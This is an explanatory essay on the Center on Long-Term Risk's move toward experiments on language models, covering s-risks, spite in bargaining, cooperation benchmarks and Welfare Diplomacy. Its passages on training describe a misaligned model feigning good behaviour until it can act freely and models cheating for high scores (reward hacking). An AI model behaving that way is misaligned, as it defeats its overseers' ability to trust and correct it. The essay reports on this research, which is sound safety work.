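# The Center on Long-Term Risk's turn to experiments on language models, 2023 to 2024

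## What did CLR work on before, and what changed in 2023 and 2024?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence. Its main ethical concern is involuntary suffering in people, animals and any future artificial minds. According to its *About us* page, its staff believe that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. They most want to prevent s-risks, short for "risks of astronomical suffering". CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* describes these as scenarios that trap a significant fraction of future sentient beings in intense misery. CLR's more technical definition is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" is relative to the suffering one should expect in the future.

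CLR grew out of a Swiss student group and worked for some years as the Foundational Research Institute. It coined the term "s-risks" in 2016 and dropped its other projects in 2019 to concentrate on research. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021, and then became an independent British charity, according to its *Transparency* page. Its money comes from individual donors and foundations, including Macroscopic Ventures (called Polaris Ventures until 2025) and Open Philanthropy.

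### Conflict that leaves everyone worse off

By 2022 most of CLR's research effort went into conflict between AI systems. This work built on a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, who later became CLR's executive director. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) asked why capable agents might end up in a fight they would all rather have avoided.

Such fights can arise in mixed-motive games, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One of Clifton's examples is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each does better by convincing the other that he or she won't swerve, and if both try this, they crash.

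War can be wasteful in the same way. Clifton took an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each of them. If they fight, the first country wins with probability *p*, and each country loses *c* from the fighting. War is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. Suppose that both trust a war simulator that gives the same odds. Letting a single run of the simulator decide who gets the territory would be worth *pd* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second. Each country avoids losing *c*, so both should prefer the simulation to the war.

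To explain why rational agents might still fight, Clifton drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who had proposed that the parties may be unable to commit to a settlement, that they may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or that the stakes may be impossible to divide. The simulator addresses indivisible stakes but leaves the problems of commitment and private information. Clifton expected AI to change both, because AI systems may be able to rewrite themselves, model one another closely and bind themselves to a course of action in ways that people cannot. One danger is a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to make an irrevocable demand before the other does.

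Bargaining failures could lead to suffering mainly through threats. An agent that wants concessions has a reason to threaten whatever its opponent cares about most, and if the opponent cares about suffering, the agent may threaten to cause a great deal of it. Carrying out the threat hurts the target and usually the threatener too, so a breakdown in bargaining could cause astronomical suffering while benefiting neither side.

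Much of CLR's theoretical work looked for ways to limit this damage. A central idea is the safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines as a change to agents' bargaining strategies that makes all parties better off, whatever their original strategies were. This is attractive because the agents do not first have to agree on what would be fair.

CLR's earlier work was not purely theoretical. Clifton's agenda had a section on contemporary AI architectures, and CLR's *Research* page lists a 2020 paper in which Clifton and Maxime Riché built learning agents that cooperate with copies of themselves and punish a partner who defects. They tested these agents in two simulated social dilemmas. CLR later moved to studying language models and the dispositions (stable tendencies to act in one way over another) that they pick up in training.

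### The argument of 2022

The alignment field was already trying to make AI systems do what people want, so CLR's researchers had to explain why anyone should work on conflict separately. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out two conditions, both of which must hold. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

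The first condition is that AGI systems will sometimes fight even though fighting wastes resources. A system might not mind the waste, for instance because it is spiteful and wants its rival to lose. Or systems might develop the abilities needed to wage a conflict before those needed to avoid one.

The second condition concerns intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. Clifton and colleagues thought intent alignment was neither enough to prevent unwanted conflict nor the only way to prevent it. If it were both, separate work on conflict would be redundant. An aligned system could still lock itself into a disastrous commitment before consulting its overseers, or misjudge what they would accept in a bargain. And if alignment failed, developers might still have some crude influence over how hostile the system's goals were, even if they couldn't choose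 those goals.

They also addressed the objection that aligned AI assistants could do this research later and much faster. They granted a good part of it and recommended giving low priority to any question that can wait. But AI systems might become irreversibly misaligned before they can help, and in that case nobody could hand the problem to them.

Clifton and colleagues ended with two recommendations. One was to work out how aligned systems should bargain, aiming to produce a manual for the people who oversee them. The other was to study where conflict-seeking preferences come from, so that developers could avoid instilling them. They thought measuring cooperative behaviour in existing language models could help with both. CLR's two main plans for 2024 follow these recommendations closely.

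CLR's turn to language models began in 2022. In that year's review, its staff reported that they were building a dataset for testing language models on cooperation, along with methods for generating more test material automatically. They were also developing ways to study how models reason about conflict, so that evaluators could tell when a model had gained the abilities that a catastrophic conflict requires. The reason they gave was that anyone who hopes to intervene on advanced systems should practise on existing ones. Advice from alignment researchers had also moved some of their attention towards these areas, while the posts on AGI conflict had drawn little engagement. For 2023, they planned to scope out an agenda for assessing models' cooperative capabilities.

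### Money, leadership and the plans for 2024

CLR was short of money at the start of 2023. It had cut its planned budget for the year by 30 per cent, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts to stretch the reserves to six months. The shortage did not last. The figures below come from Open Charities' *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, a public record of the charity's accounts.

| Period ending | Income | Spending | Employees |
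|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | 15 |
| December 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | 13 |
| December 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | 17 |

The first row covers almost eighteen months, starting in July 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), so annual spending grew faster than the table suggests. Staff growth during 2024 fits a plan to hire, but the totals don't show how many of the new people ran experiments.

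CLR's leadership also changed in August 2023, when Clifton, one of the lead researchers, became sole executive director. Before that, a group of lead researchers had run CLR together with a director of operations. Clifton had led the group that studied the causes of conflict and had started testing language models. Three people left the staff that year and two joined.

In a review of 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clifton sorted the year's research into four areas:

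- commitment races and safe Pareto improvements
- ways to implement surrogate goals, which are extra goals meant to draw threats away from what an agent's principal really values
- dispositions that make conflict more likely
- evaluations of language models

The first area was theory, and most of that work stayed private. The second was largely conceptual, although a project to implement surrogate goals in existing language models was under way. The third had so far produced an argument about spite. Only the fourth consisted mainly of tests on models, and Clifton described part of it as "cheap exploratory work" with GPT-4 and Claude.

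Clifton then named two priorities for 2024. The first was an "overseer's manual", a set of recommendations to help the people in charge of advanced AI systems keep those systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies. The second was to evaluate language models systematically. CLR would write an empirical research agenda for this work and hire researchers and engineers in the first quarter. Clifton reasoned that to prevent spite and similar properties, people must be able to measure them and know how different kinds of training affect them.

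Clifton acknowledged that it was "a bit unclear" how much CLR could learn from contemporary models about the systems it ultimately cared about. The case for going ahead anyway was that CLR would gain practice at running evaluations, get feedback from alignment researchers, and be well placed once more advanced models arrived. Those benefits could hold even if no early result carried over to the later models.

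CLR was $770,000 short of its target budget for 2024. Clifton said that the full budget would pay for more researchers, a larger summer fellowship and research that used more computing power. CLR was also considering a presence in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much AI research takes place, and intended to raise money for that separately. When it advertised its 2024 fellowship, it still did not know whether the fellows would work in London or Berkeley. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists a London address as CLR's principal office.

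The fellowship advertisement, which listed eight mentors, also shows who was working on what in early 2024. Mia Taylor, Clifton and Julian Stastny wanted to supervise work on language models, such as designing evaluations for conflict-prone behaviour and finding out which training methods encourage or suppress it. Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé offered game theory for AI systems that can read one another's code. Tristan Cook offered mostly strategic modelling, plus one topic on building systems out of language models that would be less prone to commitment races. David Althaus offered research on malevolent actors and ideological fanaticism, and Caspar Oesterheld offered any of his academic interests. Three of the eight mentors, including the executive director, therefore put experiments on language models first.

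### The Measurement Research Agenda

The empirical agenda came out in June 2024, some months later than planned. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed to identify "s-risk conducive properties", which would make an advanced AI system more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. It also proposed to design ways of measuring these properties and to use the measurements to learn how training and prompting produce them.

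Taylor used a distinction from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, to explain how this work might be useful. Research is valuable under the "product model" because it settles particular questions, and under the "field-building model" because it makes a community of researchers better at their work.

Taylor hoped the work would produce precise definitions of the dangerous properties, which would give outside researchers something concrete to work on. Taylor also hoped for tests that might one day apply to the powerful systems CLR worries about, and for an understanding of how the properties emerge, which could inform advice to developers.

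The last two each faced serious obstacles. A test is useful here only if it predicts what a system will do in a high-stakes conflict with another powerful system, and nobody can simulate such a conflict well enough to check. The best substitute is to check whether a test predicts behaviour across situations that researchers can observe, but this leaves the most important prediction, how the system will behave in such a conflict, unverified.

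Taylor also thought technical work was most likely to make a difference in systems that are not fully intent-aligned. A fully aligned system would probably try to remove a dangerous property unprompted if its operator disliked it, and an operator who liked the property would not want a technical fix. Taylor was "fairly uncertain" how far anyone could influence systems that are not fully aligned. Researchers might manage to remove a dangerous capability or train a missing beneficial one. For preferences and tendencies, Taylor again hoped for coarse control where full alignment had failed.

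These doubts explain why Taylor was "more bullish" about field-building. The work would teach CLR's staff to define properties precisely, design measurements and run experiments on language models, and those skills would stay useful even if the first results did not. Taylor thought it pretty likely that new considerations or opportunities would force a major change of direction within a few years, so an agenda that left CLR able to respond was worth more than one that depended entirely on a particular finding. Taylor therefore thought CLR should not spend long on tasks such as tuning prompts to get the best effect from a current model, since they would teach the staff little.

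The field-building argument is sound, but almost any competent experiment on a language model would build the same skills. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that spite or punitiveness was the right thing to study, which still depends on the conceptual arguments.

### How much of a turn was it?

CLR's research page lists five outputs for 2023 and seven for 2024. Eleven of the twelve are works of theory, strategy or philosophy, on subjects such as decision theory, bargaining and the misuse of AI. The twelfth, Taylor's agenda, is a plan for experiments and contains no results.

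This count understates the empirical work. It leaves out *Welfare Diplomacy*, a test of cooperation between language models that CLR staff wrote with outside collaborators in 2023 and that the trustees named among that year's outputs. It also leaves out unfinished projects. In mid-2024 Riché was testing how bargaining behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others, and Stastny was studying whether developers can steer a misaligned model's behaviour indirectly. Much of the theory also stayed unpublished, partly because CLR considers it potentially harmful to draw attention to s-risks, so publications are a poor guide to how its researchers spent their time.

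The trustees' reports also suggest continuity. The trustees list the same four research areas, in the same words, for 2023 and 2024. Of their five examples of research for 2024, two are papers on safe Pareto improvements and one is Taylor's agenda.

Clifton and colleagues had conceived the overseer's manual in 2022 for the overseers of intent-aligned systems, who could follow good advice about bargaining if they had it. Taylor's agenda was mainly about systems that are not fully aligned, where such advice might be ignored. CLR had reason to pursue both, and so to continue its theoretical work, because it did not know which kind of system would come first. The manual does not appear among the trustees' examples of work published or in progress in 2024.

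Clifton stepped down as executive director in late 2024. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) committed most of CLR's research effort to an empirical agenda on language models, though they had not yet chosen its subject.

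## Why did CLR single out spite?

In 2022, Clifton and colleagues had suggested that developers who failed to align an AI system might still manage to make its goals less hostile. In September 2023, CLR researchers Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton applied that idea to one preference in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They asked which forms of misalignment would have especially bad results, and whether anyone could prevent those forms even if alignment as a whole failed. They proposed spite as a candidate. They weren't confident that the plan would work, but they thought current knowledge of alignment didn't rule it out and some measures might be undemanding enough for AI developers to accept.

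### What counts as spite

On their definition, an agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. A shopkeeper who cuts prices to win a rival's customers harms the rival but isn't spiteful, because the shopkeeper would be just as happy to gain the customers some other way.

A spiteful agent may value frustrating others whoever they are (generalised spite), harming those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm (vengefulness), or harming members of a particular group (group-specific spite). Macé and colleagues think generalised spite is rare in people, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. Hostility to outsiders is more common than generalised spite and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

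CLR did not want AI systems that never punish, since other agents could take advantage of them. But vengefulness, which is easy to confuse with deterrence, has a different motive. An agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to continue once punishment can no longer deter anyone, while a vengeful agent does. People often want revenge for its own sake, though vengefulness may have evolved because it deters. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on revenge, which reports that people who set punishments pay more attention to the seriousness of the offence than to preventing future harm. In economic games, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

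Spite also differs from sadism. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, written in September 2024, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering. A purely spiteful agent wants to thwart its victim whether or not the victim suffers. The two overlap when an agent thwarts someone in order to make them suffer.

### How spite makes conflict worse

An agent that values harming others may do so even when no dispute provokes it. Spite is also dangerous in bargaining because it makes war more attractive. A spiteful agent values its rival's losses, which partly make up for its own, and it gets more from winning because its rival ends up with less.

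The following example does not come from the post. Two agents must divide 100 units. If they fight, they destroy 40 units and each can expect to end up with 30. Each agent values an outcome at its own share minus *a* times the other's share, so *a* measures how spiteful the agent is. Fighting is worth 30 − 30*a* to each of them.

If they settle and A gets *x*, B gets 100 − *x*. The settlement is worth *x* − *a*(100 − *x*) to A, who prefers it to fighting when

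*x* − *a*(100 − *x*) > 30 − 30*a*, which simplifies to *x* > (30 + 70*a*) / (1 + *a*).

B is in the same position and needs the same minimum. Subtracting both minimums from 100 leaves 40(1 − *a*) / (1 + *a*), the width of the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

| Spite (*a*) | Minimum share for each | Range for A's share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 | 13.3 |
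| 1 | 50 | none | 0 |

At *a* = 0.5 a peaceful settlement still exists, but the agents are more likely to miss it. If A demands 60 units without knowing how spiteful B is, a B without spite accepts the remaining 40, while a B with *a* = 0.5 prefers to fight. Macé and colleagues trace costly conflict to gambles like this, in which an agent weighs a better deal against the risk that the other side will refuse. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures to be especially likely between AI and humans, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure.

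The problem is different at *a* = 1, because each agent's gain is exactly the other's loss and there is no split that both prefer to fighting. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, define a conflict as costly if some other outcome would be better for every party. By that definition, the war between A and B isn't costly, even though it destroys 40 units that somebody else might have needed. Credible promises and shared information can prevent many wars, but not a war between two agents who have nothing to gain from a settlement.

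Macé and colleagues added that spite doesn't necessarily increase the expected harm from conflict. In the model, for example, an opponent who knows about the spite may offer more. They also thought that conflict between AIs would reduce the value of the future mainly when at least one of the AIs was sufficiently aligned with human intentions, because otherwise the AIs would ignore human preferences with or without a war. Spite among aligned AIs could do further damage by keeping them from forming alliances to deter misaligned ones.

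CLR targeted preferences because agents have a reason to preserve them. An agent will drop a bargaining tactic when it finds a better one, but if it let its goals change, it would later stop pursuing what it now wants. Removing spite during training might therefore have a lasting effect.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) offer a counterargument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an AGI might change its own goals to bargain, make threats or resist blackmail more effectively. This would help only if other agents could at least partly observe those goals. If Miller and colleagues are right, preferences may be least stable in the strategic situations that concern CLR most, and an AI that finished training without spite might adopt it later.

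### How training might produce it

Developers have no reason to want a spiteful AI, but Macé and colleagues described four ways in which training might favour one by accident.

Spite can work as a commitment device. In the example above, suppose only A is spiteful, with *a* = 1, and B knows this. A refuses anything below 50, while B still accepts anything above 30, so A's share must fall between 50 and 70. If the two settle in the middle, A gets 60 units instead of the 50 it would have got without spite. Training that rewards A only for the units it collects would then favour spite.

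A footnote in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* on indirect evolutionary game theory, a branch of economics, explains how a preference can be intrinsic and still serve a strategic purpose. The agent wants to harm others as an end in itself, and the selection process favours agents with that preference because they score well. The theory predicts that spite gives an agent no advantage if opponents can't observe its preferences. It also predicts that spite can be favoured in games like Chicken, where one driver's readiness to go straight makes it less worthwhile for the other to do the same. Macé and colleagues therefore suggested removing such games from training.

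Spite can also raise an agent's score without influencing what anyone believes. If developers let several models compete and keep whichever scores highest, a model can win by improving its own score or by lowering everyone else's. Developers can avoid this by selecting models on absolute performance, so that hurting a rival brings no benefit in itself. They could also replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues made an exception for safety methods that depend on competition, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other.

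How much this matters depends on how developers train their models. Another reader pointed out in the comments that language model training had not so far included a phase in which agents competed. CLR remained interested in the issue. Its research page lists work from 2026 on "Social Sanction Gaming", in which agents that interact during training help or hurt one another depending on which behaviours they prefer.

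Language models learn from people, and people often retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off. A model that imitates them may learn the motive as well as the behaviour. Milder errors could contribute too. Human negotiators often overestimate how much one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a model might infer from their behaviour that they want the other side to lose. Macé and colleagues suggested filtering the training data and telling the people who provide demonstrations what to avoid.

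Ordinary ideas of justice might be enough to lead a model to recommend extreme punishments. Chi (2024), in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, proposed testing this by showing language models examples of punishments that people consider just and checking whether the models then recommended extreme ones. In one answer Chi mentioned, GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a resurrected Hitler. Chi admitted to having cherry-picked this answer, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

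Finally, spite might arise because a model generalises badly from its training. Macé and colleagues gave the example of agents that cooperate until someone defects and then punish the defector forever. If the threat works, nobody defects during training, so the agents never carry out the punishment. Its harshness never reduces their reward, and training does not make it milder. A simple desire to punish might also be easier for a model to learn than a calculation of which punishments deter. Developers could search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it there. They could also reward agents for benefiting others, which would counteract pressure towards spite from any source.

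All four mechanisms were hypotheses. Macé and colleagues supported them with economic theory and evidence about people but reported no experiments on AI systems, although CLR later trained models to be spiteful. Most of the remedies also require a way to tell spite from justified punishment, and in a 2024 agenda Taylor planned to develop tests for such properties. Developers would also want evidence that the remedies did not make their systems much less competitive.

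### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

If spite can win an agent a better deal, removing it can leave the agent with a worse one. In the example, A's share falls from 60 to 50 when it loses its spite. If B is the spiteful one, A gets only 40. This loss would matter if A were an aligned AI bargaining for people. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* likewise allows that spite may sometimes be desirable, because it can stop other agents from bullying a spiteful agent.

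Macé and colleagues expected the effect to be small, because other agents might not know enough about an AI's training to notice that it had become less spiteful, or might have committed to a course of action regardless. Macé and colleagues also expected their measures to matter most where alignment had failed, and people have no stake in how good a deal a misaligned AI gets. On balance, they thought reducing spite was "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

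Their first reply is in tension with the idea of spite as a commitment device, which works only if opponents can see the spite. The two could both be true if agents know more about one another in training than in a later conflict. The other three mechanisms don't depend on visibility. The second reply is weaker than it looks because developers must choose a training method before they know whether alignment will succeed. They would also remove spite from AIs that turn out to be aligned, and any resulting loss counts against the measure.

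An AI could in principle resist bullying without spite, by committing in advance to punish bullies and following through. Macé and colleagues thought this might be hard to train, especially if developers have little control over what their systems learn.

### Can anyone shape the goals of a misaligned AI?

The plan assumes that developers who fail to give an AI the goals they intended can still keep one particular goal out. Macé and colleagues considered an AI that acquires goals of its own, realises that it is in training and behaves well until it can act freely. They asked what developers could do about its goals under two accounts of how training works. Hubinger had used the same two accounts in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* to estimate the chance of such deception.

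If training is highly path-dependent, the final model depends heavily on what it learned along the way. It begins with rough motives, or "proxies", that help it score well. Some of these develop into a coherent goal. By then the model has learned enough about its training to infer that scoring highly is the best way to protect that goal. Developers therefore need to act while the proxies are still forming.

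Researchers would have to predict which proxies a given kind of training produces, and then how those proxies would turn into a final goal. Macé and colleagues said they would doubt the first prediction if, for example, long training in mixed-motive games never gave models any motives concerning other agents' preferences. They would abandon the second if models with harmful proxies consistently ended up with final goals that included no wish to harm. Critics such as Nate Soares had already argued that nobody could predict how early motives would settle into a final goal. Macé and colleagues thought that debate was too undeveloped to support a strong conclusion.

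Under low path-dependence, training produces much the same model whatever route it takes. The result depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, and on the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to favour. Developers could choose a loss function that doesn't reward harming others, but this would help only if the model adopted a goal resembling the loss function and kept to it in unfamiliar situations. If networks tend towards deception, the model may have an unrelated goal and pursue the loss function only for show. Changing the loss function may then have little effect on that goal.

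So the plan could fail under either account. But keeping out one crude preference may be easier than instilling everything that people value. Chi similarly noted that some good traits might be no harder to train than obedience, and suggested trying many simple interventions in the hope that at least one would last.

Other researchers have since proposed choosing which misaligned motive an AI develops. One example is *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, published in 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Models sometimes cheat in training to get a high score, which can teach them dangerous motives. Redwood proposes giving the model a harmless motive for cheating, a desire to score well on the task at hand, before the training in which it might cheat. When people later use the model, they tell it that it will receive full marks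 whatever it does. This satisfies the desire, which then gives the model no reason to cheat.

Macé and colleagues wanted to keep a model from acquiring a bad motive, and Redwood Research wants to instill a tolerable one. Both approaches depend on early motives having predictable effects later. Redwood was unsure whether the motive it proposed, a desire for a high score, would displace the model's better motives, and warned that it might make cheating more frequent. It was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal.

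CLR's own researchers have continued in this direction. In a 2026 post, Riché and colleagues argue that rewards determine a model's behavior much more tightly than its motives. Developers might therefore be able to influence those motives without stopping the model from earning high rewards, and so without giving it a reason to deceive them.

### Why not all the dark traits?

Psychologists group spitefulness with other "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and sadism. A reader commenting on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cited a 2018 study of 1,261 participants by Moshagen and colleagues. Spitefulness had a correlation of 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers suggested that all these traits express one underlying tendency to pursue one's own interests whatever the harm to others. If AI systems have a similar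 tendency, reducing any of the other traits might also reduce spite.

A reader of *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* asked why researchers should concentrate on spite instead of malevolence in general, and raised ideological fanaticism as another concern. A commenter named Anthony, presumably DiGiovanni, replied that spite had been studied more than other malevolent preferences, and that researchers might emphasise it less as the field matured. He also thought, with less confidence, that it was easier to say which training environments would encourage spite than which would encourage fanaticism. The reader answered that developers could influence the other traits too, for instance by asking the people who rate a model's answers to penalise malevolent or fanatical ones.

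Spite was therefore partly a convenient place to start. Macé and colleagues named risk-seeking and an excessive concern for honour or status as other preferences worth preventing that they might study. The correlations in people don't settle how broad the work should be, because those traits may go together for evolutionary or social reasons that don't apply to AI.

Later experiments partly supported the reader's suggestion. In a 2026 paper listed on CLR's research page, Hunter and colleagues strengthened one trait at a time in language models and measured how the others changed. The pattern partly resembled the correlations found in people, and three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variation. But different training methods produced different patterns, so correlations in people are only a rough guide to what a model will learn. By then CLR had widened its focus, and its summary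 of its later agenda lists spitefulness alongside sadism and punitiveness.

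## How did CLR try to measure these dispositions, and what did it find?

CLR began by measuring cooperation. Six months before Macé and colleagues published their argument about spite, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, set out to build a large and varied set of small conflicts and see how language models handled them. They needed to know the exact incentives in each conflict because these affect whether a choice is sensible. For example, refusing to cooperate may make sense with a stranger the player will never meet again, but often not with a regular partner.

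### Writing conflicts with known incentives

Chan and colleagues adapted four games that economists use to study people:

- **Dictator game.** One player divides something valuable and the other must accept. The model chose a generous, equal or stingy split.
- **Ultimatum game.** The receiver may reject the offer, and normally both players then get nothing. In CLR's version the proposer keeps their share, because the researchers struggled to find convincing reasons why it should vanish. A receiver who rejects a stingy offer therefore gives up money without hurting the proposer.
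- **Punishment game.** Someone has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification. The model chose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma was the hardest to write. Let *R* be each player's payoff if both cooperate and *P* the payoff if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the other player gets *S*. The game requires *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Stories built around numbers proved difficult to write, so Chan and colleagues broke the ordering into three conditions that a writer could explain and a reader could check:

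- Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (*R* > *P*).
- Each player prefers to defect, whatever the other does (*T* > *R* and *P* > *S*).
- A player who defects gains at the other's expense (*R* > *S* and *T* > *P*).

One writer imagined a civil war between the east and west coasts of the United States. Either coast could conquer the other by attacking, but if both attacked, the states in between would unite against both.

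Crowdworkers wrote 297 scenarios, which Chan and colleagues corrected or rejected themselves. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 wrote another 1,200. Three contractors answered a list of questions about each machine-written scenario, and a scenario was dropped if at least two of them failed it on any one question. Chan and colleagues then answered the same questions for 20 scenarios from each game. The last column below gives what they called the false-positive rate, the share of these scenarios for which they disagreed with the contractors' majority on at least one question.

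| Game | Human-written, accepted | Machine-written, accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum | 101 of 118 | 115 of 400 | 28% |
| Punishment | 94 of 99 | 294 of 400 | 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46 of 80 | 136 of 400 | 85% |

The two acceptance columns aren't comparable, because only the human-written scenarios were edited. But both crowdworkers and the model had trouble with the prisoner's dilemma. The crowdworkers often described a different game, such as Chicken, and the model often gave incoherent reasons for defecting. In the dictator and ultimatum games, the model's most common mistake was to have someone divide something they had no authority to divide.

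The final set had 786 scenarios, 241 written by people and 545 by the model. Of the 182 prisoner's dilemmas, 136 were machine-written and had passed the least reliable check. A single disputed answer counted as a false positive, so the 85 per cent figure may include some usable scenarios. Even so, it meant that nobody could be confident about the incentives in most of the prisoner's dilemmas.

Chan and colleagues expected better models to make this work easier, and they have. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 1,816 scenarios about AI risks, based on six standard games. They kept 1,535 (85 per cent), and the payoffs were ordered correctly in 99.7 per cent of those. However, GPT-5.1 also filtered the scenarios, and only a small human check tested whether the stories matched the games. Two people read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed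 on the game for 26 of them.

### What the models of 2023 chose

Chan and colleagues gave their scenarios to several sizes of GPT-3 and to UnifiedQA, a family of question-answering models. Among the GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions, larger ones more often chose equal splits and proportionate punishments, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and rejected stingy offers. UnifiedQA and the GPT-3 models without that training changed little with size. Chan and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at picking up common ideas of fairness from their training text, and that instruction training was crucial.

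The models behaved much the same whether the scenario described a single meeting, an endlessly repeated relationship or neither. This surprised the researchers, because repetition can give players a reason to cooperate. The models' cooperation may therefore have reflected a habit of giving conventionally fair answers more than an understanding of the incentives. When the researchers told the largest model to act as a game theorist, it offered fewer equal splits and cooperated less. Telling it to be wise, altruistic or "tough but fair" made little difference.

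The researchers also held 36 conversations in which text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, advised someone in a conflict. Its first advice was cooperative in 29. In the punishment game it recommended the lenient option seven times out of nine, which could be too weak to deter anyone. The researchers then argued against its advice, sometimes telling it that the other party was an enemy, but it changed its recommendation in only 12 conversations. In 15 conversations it proposed something that wasn't on the list, such as negotiation, which a multiple-choice test would have missed.

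These models are long out of date, and their choices are weak evidence about current ones. If anything, the older models were too forgiving, and CLR's next test found the same fault in a more demanding setting.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then move military units to capture territories called supply centres. The first player to hold 18 supply centres wins. Since one player's gain is always a loss for others, the game rewards deception and betrayal, and no agreement can leave all seven better off.

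Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the rules so that such agreements became possible. Erlebach worked on the project as a CLR summer fellow, and Clifton was one of its two supervisors. They made three changes:

- After each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of units they have.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
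- Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner.

A country with five centres and two units therefore earns three points that year. With no units it would earn five, but its neighbours could then invade unopposed. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, everyone can disarm early and no one has a reason to break the arrangement, provided the others would punish anyone who did. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points, but it also leaves time for someone to rearm and attack, so the players must be able to organise a response.

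The researchers tested GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model played all seven countries for ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The researchers scored each game by multiplying together the seven countries' average points per year and taking the seventh root, so a model could not score well by enriching some countries if it left another with nothing.

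GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than choosing moves at random, but many of the other models did no better or did worse. Each model played only five games because the long prompts made each game expensive.

The researchers then tested what happened when one country stopped cooperating. Their "exploiter" played like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three game years had passed. It then switched to a conquest strategy from a program trained on ordinary Diplomacy. Once it had taken enough territory, or the end of the game was near, it disarmed and collected points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. When there were two, the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did, because they had to share what they conquered.

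The victims often disarmed beside an openly aggressive neighbour and failed to organise a defence. Mukobi and colleagues called them "extremely dovish and credulous". The conquest strategy came from another kind of program, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would exploit one another this way. Language models that the researchers prompted to exploit others were much less effective at it.

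The argument about spite concerns an AI system's preferences, but Welfare Diplomacy measures cooperative ability, so a low score could reflect either spite or poor play. CLR's staff also looked briefly for troubling behaviour that might deserve closer study. They observed GPT-4 and Claude in scenarios from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that other researchers had built to test for deception, harm and power-seeking. Clifton reported no particular findings from this search in the review of 2023.

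### What to measure

The agenda of June 2024 put these scattered efforts in order. Taylor divided s-risk-conducive properties into three categories.

Other groups were already testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to act autonomously or fight on a large scale. A system that failed the autonomy tests of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would be unlikely to wage a conflict against its creators' wishes. Taylor therefore left this category to others.

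A system may also lack capabilities that would help it avoid conflict. It might fail to find an agreement that benefits everyone, as many models did in Welfare Diplomacy, or be unable to design safeguards such as surrogate goals.

The remaining category, propensities, included spite, vengefulness, and tendencies to make large threats, to escalate, and to punish wrongdoers too severely (which Taylor called "punitiveness"). Taylor also included indifference to risk and a liking for it, because fighting usually makes an agent's final share of resources less predictable, and an agent that doesn't mind this has less reason to avoid a fight.

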